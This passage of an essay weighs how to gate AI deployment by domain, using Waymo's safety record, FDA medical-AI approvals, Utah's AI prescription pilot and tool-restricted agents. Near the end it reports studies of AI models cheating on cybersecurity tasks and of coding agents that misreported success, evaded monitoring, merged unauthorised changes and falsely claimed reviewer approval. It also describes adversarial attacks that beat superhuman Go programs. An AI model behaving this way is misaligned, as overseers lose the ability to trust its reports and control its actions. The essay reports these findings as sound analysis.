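| 2 | 0.09 to 2.66 | Could be higher or lower |
| 3 | 0.23 to 3.23 | Could be higher or lower |

The comparison is rough, since RAND's rate counts people killed and includes freeways. But no row in the table could show whether Waymo's cars kill fewer or more people than human drivers do. At least one of the crashes was fatal, and it counts against Waymo even though its car was stopped. In January 2025, a speeding driver in San Francisco hit a line of stopped vehicles, including an empty Waymo, and a person in another car died.

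Measuring the death rate precisely would take much longer. The margin of error on a count of *k* deaths is about 1.96/√*k*, so getting within 20 per cent requires 96 deaths, or 8.8 billion miles at the human rate. NHTSA put Waymo's driving at about two million miles a week in October 2025. At that pace, 8.8 billion miles would take 85 years. Waymo has since increased its weekly mileage, but its software will also have changed many times before it reaches that total.

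It is still reasonable to expect fewer deaths. Cars that avoid most serious injuries will presumably avoid many fatal crashes too, and they don't speed or drive drunk. Waymo has also simulated fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, replacing one of the human drivers with its software. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had initiated the crash, and 82 per cent when it replaced the other driver. These are good arguments, but it will be a long time before anyone can demonstrate the improvement from the death rate itself.

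### Stopped school buses

In the United States, drivers must stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and its stop arm out, because children may be crossing. In autumn 2025, Waymo's cars began driving on too early after stopping for these buses.

NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo filed, explains why. The cars had long been programmed to get out of the way of priority vehicles such as buses. A software release of 20 August 2025 changed how they predicted other road users' next actions, so the software could misjudge a car waiting behind a stopped school bus as blocking the bus and move it out of the way. The release went to most of the fleet in mid-September, and the first known case followed on 22 September. Waymo's engineers found the cause in October and finished updating all 3,067 affected cars on 17 November. By then, the cars had received 12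 citations but had not hit anyone.

Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that Waymo believed its cars were now better than human drivers around school buses. On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a "recall query" into 2,895 cars to check whether the software fix was adequate. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the violations NHTSA identified happened after the update. Schools in Austin documented 19 violations, including one in which a car stopped briefly, then drove on while a pupil was crossing. A query is not a finding of fault, and Waymo says it has had no citations since March, as Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) notes.

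Waymo could be right that people are worse. Surveys by American school transport officials suggest that human drivers illegally pass school buses tens of millions of times a year. But each of those is one driver's mistake, whereas Waymo's software release put the same mistake in thousands of cars within weeks. Pooled mileage also can't rule out a new fault in the next release, because most of Waymo's 271.3 million miles came from earlier versions of its software. Waymo relies on separate tests before each release to catch new faults, but in August 2025 they missed this one.

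### Closed lanes and police officers

Waymo's published comparison excludes freeways because the company had driven too few miles on them for a useful comparison. It still carried passengers on freeways, and they have caused it the most trouble in 2026.

NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) lists six occasions in April when Waymos drove past ramp-closure signs into freeway construction zones in Phoenix. On 18 May, seven more drove between the cones into closed lanes in the Bay Area. The cars had either failed to recognise the construction zone or put too much weight on avoiding other hazards. Waymo restricted freeway driving, updated the software and began returning to freeways on 25 June.

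The fix did not prevent further incidents. In *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, Rivers (2026) counts eight more closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November, and another three on 9 November. The next day a Waymo tried to overtake police officers who were deliberately slowing traffic. On 11 November the DMV banned Waymo from California's freeways as an "imminent hazard to public safety". Potter explains in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that the DMV did this by adding a restriction to the company's permit. Waymo then stopped driving on freeways in its other markets too.

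On 19 November Waymo filed two recalls covering its entire driverless fleet of 4,488 cars. One concerns closed freeway lanes, a problem Waymo still has no final remedy for. The other concerns police hand signals. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) describes the crash that led to it, in which a car followed an officer's directions until something briefly hid the officer from view. Waymo had already finished updating the software for the hand-signal problem on 6 November.

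The freeway ban is somewhat encouraging for supporters of domain gates. The DMV closed freeways, where the cars were failing, and left city streets open, where the evidence was good. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* reports that the restriction will last until Waymo corrects the problems. But none of the closed-lane incidents involved a collision, so a gate based only on crashes would have let the cars stay on freeways until one hit a construction worker.

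### Whether the proof came before or after release

Waymo published its first peer-reviewed crash comparison with human drivers, covering 7.1 million miles, in 2024. By then it had been carrying the public without drivers for about four years. It did not claim beforehand to have shown that its cars were safer than human drivers. Before each release, Waymo prepares a "safety case", a structured argument, supported by test results, that the system poses no unreasonable risk. It later uses the crash comparison to check whether that argument was sound.

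Waymo could hardly have proved that its cars were safer than people before deploying them. Even a car that never crashed would need about 14 million driverless miles to show that it had fewer serious crashes than people. Miles with a safety driver don't count, because the safety driver prevents some of the crashes. A rule requiring proof from the road before deployment would therefore keep driverless cars off the road permanently. Waymo cites another RAND study, which found that deploying cars only slightly safer than people would prevent more harm than waiting for much better ones.

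In practice, a company can begin with a small fleet. If the cars turn out to drive no better than people, they will do roughly as much damage as the same number of human drivers would have done, and the company can withdraw them. A small fleet limits the harm because harm grows with the number of miles driven.

Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, shows the danger of expanding on thin evidence. In September 2023 it reported 74 per cent fewer collisions with a meaningful risk of injury than human ride-hail drivers, based on its first million driverless miles. On 2 October a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The car struck her and stopped, but its software misclassified the collision as a side impact, so it tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. Later that month the California DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits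 and accused the company of withholding video of the dragging, which Cruise disputed. General Motors stopped funding the service in December 2024.

Human drivers would have about 0.4 serious crashes per million miles, according to Waymo's San Francisco benchmark. Cruise's comparison could not have shown much about severe crashes, and it did not cover what the car would do after one.

Tesla's early record is thinner still. Its robotaxi service opened in Austin in June 2025 with an employee in the passenger seat of each car, and Tesla began to offer some rides without one in January 2026. By the middle of that month it had reported 14 crashes over a distance that the news site Electrek estimated at 800,000 miles. That count is hard to interpret because it includes minor bumps and Tesla had withheld the crash descriptions as confidential. Over the same distance, human drivers on the Austin streets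 where Waymo operates would have had 2.6 injury crashes and only 0.14 serious ones, so the absence of serious crashes would have been almost no evidence of safety, especially with an employee ready to intervene. Tesla expanded faster than its evidence justified, and it gave outsiders much less information for judging its safety.

### Superhuman programs that lose at Go

Waymo's figures describe ordinary traffic, where few people are trying to make the car fail. Go programs have lost to opponents who deliberately looked for their weaknesses.

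KataGo is a freely available Go program that plays far better than any human. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained a second program solely to beat it, with unlimited practice against a fixed copy of KataGo. The second program won more than 97 per cent of games against KataGo at superhuman settings, even though human amateurs could beat the second program.

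The adversary's main trick was to lure KataGo into building a large ring of stones, then slowly surround the ring. KataGo treated these stones as safe until it was too late. A person can see the danger and learn the method. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur and one of the researchers, used it to beat superhuman programs without a computer's help. The attack also worked on other leading Go programs that had never played the adversary, so the weakness was not unique to KataGo.

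KataGo's developers responded by adding positions of this kind to its training. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tom Tseng and colleagues tested that defence and two others: training the program against a succession of new adversaries, and replacing its neural network with a different design. The defences helped against attacks the programs had already met, but freshly trained adversaries still won roughly 80 to 90 per cent of games against each defended program, mostly with new variations on the same ring.

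Go should be an easy case for proving superhuman performance, because the rules never change, each game has a clear result, and a program can practise against itself millions of times. KataGo is easily superhuman in the sense that it beats any human opponent who plays normally, but not in the sense of having no weakness that a person could learn to exploit. Its developers' first attempt to fix this problem failed.

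In 2023, protesters in San Francisco found that they could immobilise a robotaxi by putting a traffic cone on its bonnet. Stopping is a fairly safe way to fail. The clinic's prescription system would be harder to protect, because some patients want drugs that they shouldn't have and would keep rewording their requests until one worked. Its trial would need to include people paid to do the same, and their success rate should be counted separately from the average.

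## Medical AI approvals, from single tasks to general models

A company that wants to sell software for diagnosing or treating disease in the United States generally needs authorisation from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) for a stated purpose. This requirement is a domain gate, and it existed long before anyone proposed one for AI. By December 2025 the FDA had authorised 1,357 devices that use AI. Most of their makers did not have to show that the product outperforms a doctor. The agency is now working out how to regulate general models, which have no single purpose to test.

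### Authorisation for an intended use

As the Bipartisan Policy Center (2025) explains, US law treats AI as a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose, cure, mitigate, treat or prevent disease. The FDA doesn't typically regulate AI that schedules appointments, handles bills or gives general wellness information. The agency infers a product's purpose largely from the maker's claims in labels and advertising, so a program's code alone isn't enough to determine its legal status.

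Whether an AI product needs FDA authorisation depends heavily on what its maker claims it does. In 2024 Dexcom added a generative AI feature to its over-the-counter glucose sensors. The feature analyses users' data and makes wellness recommendations. Dexcom said it needed no FDA submission, according to the trade publication MedTech Dive. In July 2026 the company joined an FDA pilot with a program meant partly to help screen people for prediabetes and type 2 diabetes. Both products turn glucose readings into advice, but screening for a disease is a medical purpose and would normally need authorisation.

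A medical device's intended use restricts its maker more than the doctors who use it. US doctors may generally use an authorised device for purposes its maker can't advertise, such as running a scan reader meant for adults on a child's scan. An ordinary scan reader can be misused in only limited ways because its training is narrow, but a general model lacks that limit.

### Clearance by similarity

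A new device can reach the market by three main routes. Premarket approval, for the riskiest devices, requires clinical evidence of safety and effectiveness. The De Novo route is for novel, lower-risk devices, whose makers must show safety and effectiveness without relying on comparison to an earlier device. The 510(k) route is by far the most common, and requires the maker to show "substantial equivalence" to a device already on the market, called the predicate. *Reproducibility Before Treatment Decision Rules*, a review of AI for heart scans, reports that 97.1 per cent of 1,016 authorised AI devices took the 510(k) route.

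To qualify, a device must have the same intended use as its predicate, the older product it is compared with. It may use different technology if this raises no new kind of safety question and the device is about as safe and effective as the predicate. The FDA often asks for test results, but it judges the device against the older product. For example, a new device that helps radiologists measure lung nodules doesn't have to improve patients' health if its predicate didn't.

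Small losses can also add up along a chain of predicates. Suppose the first device catches 90 per cent of cases, and each new one passes if it is at most two percentage points worse than the one before. The fifth successor could catch only 80 per cent, which would fail the same test against the original. FDA reviewers can reject such a device, but comparing it only with the previous one won't reveal the cumulative loss.

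The 510(k) route is easier to defend when a doctor stays in charge. If a program outlines the heart on a scan and a cardiologist checks the outline, it seems reasonable to ask only that the program works as well as existing ones. The case is much weaker for a system that acts alone, because no doctor checks for errors before they affect the patient.

### IDx-DR, the first system to diagnose alone

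In April 2018 the FDA authorised IDx-DR, which screens for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina's blood vessels that can cause blindness. It was the first AI system the agency allowed to make a diagnostic decision without a clinician interpreting the images. A staff member at an ordinary doctor's surgery photographs both eyes. If the pictures are good enough, the software either refers the patient to an eye specialist or recommends another screening in 12 months.

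IDx-DR had no suitable predicate, so it took the De Novo route. Michael Abràmoff, the ophthalmologist who founded the company behind it, and colleagues published the main trial in 2018. They recruited 900 people with diabetes and no known retinopathy at ten primary care sites. Existing staff with no experience of photographing retinas took the photographs for IDx-DR after only a short standard training. Specialist photographers then took more extensive images of the same patients. Experts at a reading centre in Wisconsin graded those images without knowing IDx-DR's results, and the trial used their grades as the correct answers.

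The researchers had set two minimum standards in advance. Sensitivity, the share of patients with more than mild retinopathy whom the system refers, had to exceed 85 per cent. Specificity, the share of all other patients whom the system clears, had to exceed 82.5 per cent. IDx-DR and the reading centre both produced a usable result for 819 patients.

| | Disease present | Disease absent |
|---|---|---|
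| IDx-DR referred the patient | 173 | 65 |
| IDx-DR cleared the patient | 25 | 556 |

Sensitivity was 87.4 per cent (173/198) and specificity was 89.5 per cent (556/621). The published paper gives 87.2 and 90.7 per cent, after adjusting for how the trial recruited its patients. Both measures exceeded their thresholds, but with only 198 diseased patients, the 95 per cent confidence interval for sensitivity runs from about 82 to 91 per cent, so the true sensitivity could be below the 85 per cent threshold.

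The trial did not compare IDx-DR with doctors. Abràmoff and colleagues cited earlier studies in which eye specialists, judged against a similar photographic standard, caught roughly a third to three quarters of cases. IDx-DR may therefore be superhuman at this task, but the FDA didn't require proof of that. I think the agency was right not to, because many people with diabetes never get the yearly eye examination they need, and their alternative to IDx-DR is often no examination.

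The system's usefulness also depends on how common the disease is. If 1,000 of every 10,000 patients screened have it, the trial's figures imply that IDx-DR would refer 874 of them and miss 126. It would also refer about 945 healthy people, so fewer than half of its referrals would have the disease. These error rates are tolerable in screening, because a specialist examines everyone referred and the patients it missed should be screened again in a year, but they would be unacceptable in a system that operated on people's eyes.

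The authorisation was correspondingly narrow. It covered adults with diabetes who had not already been diagnosed with retinopathy, and it specified which camera to use. It excluded pregnant women and people with symptoms such as persistent vision loss. IDx-DR does not screen for glaucoma, so a patient with a negative result could still be losing their sight to another disease.

IDx-DR is close to what supporters of narrow-first deployment want. Its training and authorised use are narrow, and it met preset thresholds when tested in the kind of setting where people would use it. It also led to stricter requirements for later devices that used the 510(k) route, which relies on similarity to an earlier device. When the FDA cleared a rival, EyeArt, by comparing it with IDx-DR in 2020, the agency already required clinical performance data for devices of this type. A 510(k) clearance can therefore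 mean a good deal if the first device had to prove its performance.

### Evidence behind 1,357 devices

Few devices have evidence as good as IDx-DR's. In *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026) looked for trials of every AI device the FDA had authorised by 5 December 2025. They searched a medical database for studies that named each device and traced trial numbers from the FDA's summary pages to any published results.

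| Evidence found | Devices | Share of all devices |
|---|---|---|
| Linked to a registered trial | 34 | 2.5% |
| Results posted on the trial registry | 12 | 0.9% |
| Peer-reviewed publication | 12 | 0.9% |
| Evaluated on patient-centred outcomes | 3 | 0.2% |

Patient-centred outcomes are those that matter directly to patients, such as survival, strokes, hospital readmission or quality of life. Of the 34 trials, 28 instead measured diagnostic accuracy or another stand-in for health. Companies sponsored 32 of the 34, and only nine had more than 500 participants. Radiology had 1,059 devices and three trials. Abulibdeh and colleagues describe the 34 trials as prospective, meaning that researchers planned them before collecting the data, but their breakdown lists four as retrospective.

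The figure of three is probably too low. Abulibdeh and colleagues acknowledge that they could have missed companies' private studies and unregistered trials. Their method would also tend to miss trials run after clearance, because the FDA's summaries don't usually mention them. Large trials do exist, such as Sweden's MASAI, which randomly assigned more than 100,000 women to have their mammograms read with or without AI support. With AI support, radiologists detected 29 per cent more cancers and had 44 per cent less reading to do.

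Patient outcomes are also a demanding standard. IDx-DR's trial would not meet it, because accurate referrals don't prove that anyone kept their sight. Abulibdeh and colleagues did not separate devices that assist a doctor from devices that act alone. A program that moves urgent scans to the top of a radiologist's list hardly needs a trial that measures deaths, but I would be much more worried if an autonomous system lacked one.

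Recalls suggest that the missing evidence matters. Abulibdeh and colleagues cite an analysis of 950 AI devices in which 6 per cent had been recalled, nearly half of those within a year of clearance. Most of the recalled products had no clinical validation, according to AHA's *Keep an Eye on Clinical Validation Gaps in AI-Enabled Medical Devices*. This doesn't prove that testing would have prevented the recalls, because companies that skip clinical tests may also be careless in other ways.

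Abulibdeh and colleagues want companies to produce evidence in stages, ending with a trial of at least 2,000 patients after clearance. Even that would often be too small. Suppose a device reduces the share of patients who suffer a serious complication from 5 to 4 per cent. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the improvement at the usual level of significance, each half of the trial needs about

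7.84 × (0.05 × 0.95 + 0.04 × 0.96) / (0.05 − 0.04)² ≈ 6,700 patients,

or 13,400 in all. A trial of 2,000 would detect it only about one time in five. By the time a company had recruited enough people, it would probably have replaced the software. Waymo has the same difficulty with deaths, except that its cars gather evidence simply by driving around.

### Utah's prescription pilot

In January 2026 Utah agreed to let an AI system from the company Doctronic renew prescriptions for chronic conditions, a real counterpart to the imaginary clinic. The Utah Department of Commerce, in *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026), describes this as the first state-approved programme in which an AI can legally take part in such decisions. The programme operates in a "regulatory sandbox", in which the state relaxes certain rules for one company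 and monitors what happens.

Doctronic's AI can renew a licensed clinician's prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days. It covers about 190 common drugs, excluding controlled substances and injections. Patients communicate with it by text. Doctronic's platform also gives general health advice, so the pilot is narrow mainly in what the AI is allowed to do.

Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* sets out three phases:

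1. A physician reviews every renewal before it goes to the pharmacy.
2. The company checks 10 per cent of cases.
3. The company checks cases by random sampling.

In May, the state published results from the pilot's first five months. All of them come from the first phase, so no patient received a drug based on the AI's decision alone. The next table converts the percentages in TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* into numbers per 1,000 requests.

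| AI's decision | Physician's view | Per 1,000 requests |
|---|---|---|
| Renew (72%) | Agreed (91%) | 655 |
| Renew (72%) | Wanted more information (9%) | 65 |
| Escalate to a physician (28%) | Agreed (69%) | 193 |
| Escalate to a physician (28%) | Thought it too cautious (31%) | 87 |

When the first physician wanted more information, a second one looked at the case. At least one of the two found the renewal appropriate in 97 per cent of the recommended renewals. In about 22 cases per 1,000 requests, neither did. But the second physician apparently saw only the cases that the first had questioned, so this review could only raise the approval rate. If second reviewers had also looked at the 655 approved renewals, they might well have objected to some.

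Agreement is also a limited measure because the sample was small and the physicians worked for Doctronic and judged each renewal on the information the AI had gathered. If the AI failed to ask about a symptom, the reviewer had no reason to know about it. The published figures don't include how often two physicians would disagree about the same renewals without AI, so they can't show that the system matches or outperforms a competent doctor.

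### Moving beyond full review

Stanford Law School's *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) says that physicians were to review the AI's output for the first 250 patients. If they found no serious mistakes in 250 renewals, they could be 95 per cent confident only that the rate of such mistakes was below about 1.2 per cent. Checking a tenth of cases after that would catch common problems but could easily miss rare ones. If ten of 10,000 renewals were dangerous, a 10 per cent sample would miss all ten about 35 per cent of the time.

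Utah's Medical Licensing Board asked the state to suspend the pilot in April. The board had learned of the agreement only after the launch, and argued that renewing a prescription requires a clinician to reassess the patient for problems such as side effects or new drug interactions. The state replied that physicians were still checking everything, and has since set up a working group with the board. Stanford Law School also raises the objection that doctors use expiring prescriptions to get patients in for check-ups, so a system could renew every prescription correctly and still leave more illness undetected.

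The most interesting criticism is that the AI can rely on a pharmacy dispensing record, which lists drugs but not blood tests or hospital visits. In a memo of 6 May, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy (2026) considered requiring access to full medical records but recommended only encouraging it. The office pointed out that busy surgeries often approve renewals from a queue with little individual review, and that pharmacists in most states may already give some refills based on the dispensing history alone. Requiring full records would hold Doctronic to a higher standard than these surgeries and pharmacists meet.

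This is a fair answer to "better than whom?", but the memo is less consistent about which drugs are safe to renew this way. It argues that records matter less because the list already excludes the drugs for which they matter most. But it also proposes removing flecainide, a heart-rhythm drug, and requiring recent blood tests for chlorthalidone, a diuretic, and three drugs that prevent blood clots. All five were on the list when the pilot began. Outside clinicians spotted the problem before the AI began renewing prescriptions alone, which supports having the first phase but is also a reason to worry about ending it.

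The office also objected to Doctronic's terms of service, which said the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and capped damages at the greater of $200 or six months of fees. It proposed deleting the malpractice clause and lifting the cap for renewals. Michelle Mello, a Stanford health-law scholar quoted by TechTarget, warned of "scope creep", in which a vendor makes large changes to an accepted system with much less scrutiny than it first faced. Doctronic's founders told Fierce Healthcare that they hoped to add drugs and could tune the system to approve more renewals. That tuning could safely eliminate some of the 87 over-cautious escalations per 1,000, but it may also let through cases that needed a physician.

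In August 2026, seven months after the launch, the pilot was still in its first phase. The state had begun an independent review, whose findings should count for more than the company's own physicians agreeing with its product.

### Assessing AI the way medicine assesses doctors

Eric Bressman, a physician at the University of Pennsylvania, has argued that AI tools that work like clinicians need something like a clinician's licence. The FDA is considering a version of this idea. On 18 August 2026 it published a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*. Axios first reported the paper in *FDA considers assessing AI devices like doctors* (2026). The paper contains 26 questions, sets no policy, and states that it isn't even draft guidance.

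*Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) would sort each function of a device along two axes. The first is what the function does, with four levels ranging from giving information to acting with no supervision. The second is how bad the consequences would be if someone relied on a wrong output. The examples here are invented.

| Activity | Limited harm if wrong | Severe harm if wrong |
|---|---|---|
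| Non-directive | Explains what a hay-fever tablet does | Explains the warning signs of a stroke |
| Action-directing | Tells a patient to take the tablet at night | Tells a patient to stop a blood thinner |
| Action-taking, with a clinician's supervision | Prepares a skin-cream renewal for approval | Prepares a blood-thinner renewal for approval |
| Fully autonomous | Renews the cream | Renews the blood thinner |

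If Doctronic's system moved from the first phase to the third, it would go from the third row to the fourth with no change to its software. IDx-DR would probably count as action-directing, although it is well known as an autonomous system, because it recommends a referral and leaves people to arrange it.

Before authorisation, the device would go through a "competency-based" assessment inspired by how doctors train and qualify. In the first part, benchmarking, the device answers standard sets of questions that test its clinical knowledge, analysis and safety. The second part, clinical confirmation, is closer to real practice. The device might work on past patients' records, talk to actors playing patients, or run in "shadow" mode, where it makes recommendations on live cases but nobody acts on them. The FDA is considering this because, as MedTech Dive explains, a generative device may have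 too many possible inputs and outputs for anyone to test them all.

Medical exams can't cover every patient either. They work because people who can answer hard questions about the heart can nearly always answer easy ones, and because new doctors spend years under supervision. AI abilities are less even. KataGo could beat any human at Go and still lose to a trick an amateur could learn, so a high average on a medical benchmark is poor evidence that a device has no dangerous gaps. Shadow deployment seems more promising to me, because real patients bring odd cases that no examiner would think of.

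The comparison with doctors can also mislead because a medical licence is broad, while the FDA would still evaluate the finished device for its intended use. Approval would therefore remain specific to a domain, though it would require a wider test.

Two further groups of questions concern foundation models and agents. Many devices will run on a foundation model that another company owns and can update. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) explains that the device's manufacturer would remain responsible for evaluating the finished device. The model's developer could voluntarily file information about the model with the FDA, and device makers could then refer to it. The FDA also asks how manufacturers should detect and respond to updates. This matters because one update could change every device built on the model on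 the same day. The FDA asks whether agents need extra evaluation but offers no separate framework for them.

Finally, the FDA asks whether it could accept more uncertainty before authorisation in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Lenz notes that the agency has raised this idea before but has been reluctant to act on it.

### Objections to the FDA's ideas

The FDA received more than 500 comments, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), from the country's main business lobby, supports the two axes in principle but argues that nobody could apply them consistently. The line between informing and directing is especially unclear. The Chamber also fears that regulation would jump sharply at the category boundaries, which would encourage companies to design products around the boundaries instead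 of the risks. For instance, a company might reword "stop taking this drug" as "many patients in your situation stop taking this drug", even though the patient would probably do the same thing either way.

The Chamber also objects to testing for general "competency" and prefers tests of specific tasks under defined conditions. Its position is close to that of supporters of narrow AI such as Relins and Birks. But its list of tasks includes gathering information, assessing the patient, choosing treatments, recognising when to escalate and responding to new information. A device that passed all of those tests would be doing most of a doctor's job, so for the most ambitious products, testing specific tasks may end up much the same as testing general competency.

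Doctors and hospitals care more about who is held responsible for mistakes. Vaidya (2026), in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*, reports that provider groups want the FDA to make developers responsible for safety and performance, since developers are best placed to evaluate their own tools. This seems right for faults in a model, which a clinic can't inspect, but less clearly right when a clinic uses the tool on patients it wasn't intended for.

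In the United States, the FDA regulates devices, while the states license doctors. Law360's *FDA 'Competency' Take On AI Regs Sparks Legal Concerns* reports that some legal experts question the FDA's authority over devices that can do a doctor's work. Doctronic went to a state first, and a company could end up able to choose between state and federal regulators.

### Treatment before authorisation

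The FDA is already letting a few companies treat patients with devices it has not authorised for that purpose. Its TEMPO pilot is tied to ACCESS, a payment scheme for chronic conditions within Medicare, the public insurance programme mainly for people over 65. According to the FDA's *TEMPO for Digital Health Devices Pilot Frequently Asked Questions*, the agency may choose not to enforce certain rules, including the need for authorisation, a practice it calls "enforcement discretion". It expects to select up to about ten manufacturers in each of four areas of care.

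TEMPO is open to digital devices in general, but at least one participant uses generative AI. Becker's Behavioral Health's *4 companies sign on to FDA’s digital device pilot* lists the four companies that had joined by 21 August. One of them, Limbic, offers a voice agent that delivers cognitive behavioural therapy to Medicare patients with significant depression or anxiety. Limbic's chief executive, Ross Harper, says in Fierce Healthcare's *Limbic selected to FDA pilot, will test voice AI therapy* that existing rules "were not written for generative AI in healthcare".

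Under the pilot, companies can offer the device only within ACCESS, as part of care that a clinician supervises. They must collect data on patient outcomes, and the FDA expects them to apply for authorisation eventually. Manatt's *Access Unlocked Part 2* adds that patients must give "enhanced consent". Still, FDA's *Participant Selected for TEMPO for Digital Health Devices Pilot* (2026) states that the agency has not yet evaluated whether the selected devices are effective for the uses under study.

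Like Waymo's early service, TEMPO limits harm by starting small and gathers evidence during use. Its results are harder to measure than crashes, though, because many depressed people improve within a few months whatever treatment they get. If Limbic's patients improve, that will be little evidence that Limbic helped them unless someone compares them with similar patients who had ordinary care. The FDA asks companies for performance goals and a statistical plan, which could include such a comparison but doesn't have to.

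The FDA also says it will exclude devices that could pose a serious risk to patients. This exclusion is hard to reconcile with an AI therapist for people with significant depression, some of whom will be suicidal. A clinician's supervision reduces the risk only if the clinician hears about a dangerous conversation in time.

### Patients who ask a chatbot instead

Together, these checks cover a small part of the medical advice people get from AI. On 7 January 2026, the day after Utah announced its pilot, OpenAI introduced ChatGPT Health, which can connect to a user's medical records. The company said more than 230 million people already asked ChatGPT about health and wellness every week. It also said ChatGPT Health was not intended for diagnosis or treatment.

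Under a system based on intended use, that statement strongly affects how the product is regulated. But a person who describes chest pain to a chatbot wants to know what is wrong and what to do, whatever the company intends. The FDA's discussion paper recognises part of the problem. According to the Chamber, it says that an instruction is still an instruction when "talk to your doctor" is added. Covington points out, however, that the paper avoids the more basic question of which generative AI functions count as devices.

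The evidence on how well chatbots answer medical questions is mixed. Bean and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, gave about 1,300 British adults descriptions of medical problems and asked what the condition might be and where to seek help. Some participants used one of three AI models, and the rest used whatever they normally would, usually a search engine. Tested alone, the models named a relevant condition about 95 per cent of the time. People using the models did so in fewer than 35 per cent of cases, compared with about 47 per cent for people without them. The two groups did about equally well at choosing where to seek help. The chatbot users often left out important details or failed to pick the right suggestion from several.

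The models in that experiment were from 2024, and current ones may be better at drawing out missing details. The result is still evidence against any approval process that relies on benchmarks, because the models identified conditions very well on their own, but people using them did worse at this than people who mostly used search engines.

Ramaswamy and colleagues (2026), at Mount Sinai in New York, tested ChatGPT Health on cases written by doctors. In 52 per cent of the emergencies, it recommended less urgent care than was needed. OpenAI replied that the test didn't reflect how people normally use the product. That may be true, but the maker of an authorised triage device would have had to settle that question before launch.

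A strict approval process can do harm if it leaves people with only chatbots that haven't gone through it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a chatbot gives harmful advice to 30 of every 1,000 patients a year, and that a specialised tool awaiting authorisation would harm ten. The regulator asks for another year of work, which would reduce the ten to five. The delay causes 20 extra cases of harm per 1,000 patients, and the improved tool then prevents five a year, so it takes four years to offset the harm. If most of those patients would have asked a doctor instead of a chatbot, the delay could easily be worthwhile. Regulators therefore need to know where patients would get advice during the delay.

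Approval requirements work much better for actions that need somebody's permission than for advice. A general chatbot can't renew a prescription in Utah because a pharmacy won't dispense the drug without a valid prescription. The state can therefore decide which AI systems may renew prescriptions for which drugs, even while millions of people discuss those drugs with ChatGPT. But if a chatbot tells a patient to double the dose of a blood-pressure tablet, the patient can do so with tablets they already have.

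## General agents restricted to a few tools

Developers can build barriers like Utah's prescription requirement around a general model by giving it a few tools and no other way to act. This narrows the model's actions if the tools are simple and the surrounding software works. But one powerful tool, such as a web browser, undoes most of this restriction.

### Four kinds of restriction

A language model by itself only produces text. To act, it writes a request, such as "book 10.20 on Tuesday", and ordinary software either carries it out or rejects it.

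The simplest restriction limits which tools the agent has. If the developer hasn't supplied an email tool, a request to send an email does nothing. A second restriction limits what each tool can access or change. A calendar tool might open one clinic's calendar but not another's, or add appointments but not delete them. Security engineers call this "least privilege", which means giving a program only the access its job requires.

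The developer can also run the agent in a sandbox, an environment with no connection to the internet or to the organisation's other computers. The sandbox still isolates the agent if a tool turns out to do more than its developer intended. Finally, the software can hold certain requests until a person approves them.

All four restrictions work from outside the model, so unlike written instructions, they don't depend on its good behaviour. A model can't take a forbidden action if it lacks the necessary tool, while an instruction only makes the action less likely. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, gave 22 models 23 cybersecurity tasks under three prompts. A strict prompt that listed the forbidden behaviour and threatened automatic failure reduced the rate of cheating from 33.0 to 8.5 per cent, but four of the models cheated more when told not to.

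Human approval needs the same kind of enforcement. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) examined 8,600 real sessions with coding agents. The agent seriously misrepresented its success in about 2 per cent of sessions and evaded monitoring in a similar share. Some agents merged changes into a project without authorisation or falsely claimed that a reviewing agent had approved their work. The software that carries out an action should therefore get approval directly from the reviewer, never from the agent's account of it.

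### A clinic's scheduling agent

Suppose a clinic uses a general model to arrange appointments by text message. The model has two tools. One reads the calendar and returns the free slots, without patients' names. The other writes a booking, which consists of a slot and one of eight appointment types. The software identifies the patient from a registered phone number, so the model can't book for anybody else.

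With 40 slots a day over the next 60 working days, the model can make 40 × 60 × 8 = 19,200 different bookings for a patient. A tester can have a program try every one and confirm that none double-books a doctor. If the clinic adds a 500-character box for notes, the program can no longer try every booking, because even with only 26 letters and a space there are 27⁵⁰⁰, or more than 10⁷¹⁵, different notes.

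| Possible harm | Do the tools exclude it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Changing a patient's drugs | Yes | No tool reaches the pharmacy |
| Revealing who else has an appointment | Yes | The calendar tool returns no names |
| Deleting another patient's appointment | Yes | The booking tool can only add |
| Attacking other computers | Yes | The agent has no network access and can't run code |
| Booking an urgent case three weeks ahead | No | The booking is valid |
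| Giving some groups of patients later slots | No | Each booking is valid |
| Filling the calendar with needless appointments | Partly | A limit per patient would contain it |
| Giving bad medical advice | No | The agent writes its own replies |

The last row is easy to overlook because people rarely think of conversation as a tool. If a patient mentions chest pain while asking for an appointment, the agent may book one for later in the week and send a reassuring message, even though the patient may need urgent care. The clinic could limit the agent to fixed replies, but the agent would then lose some of the flexibility that made a general model attractive.

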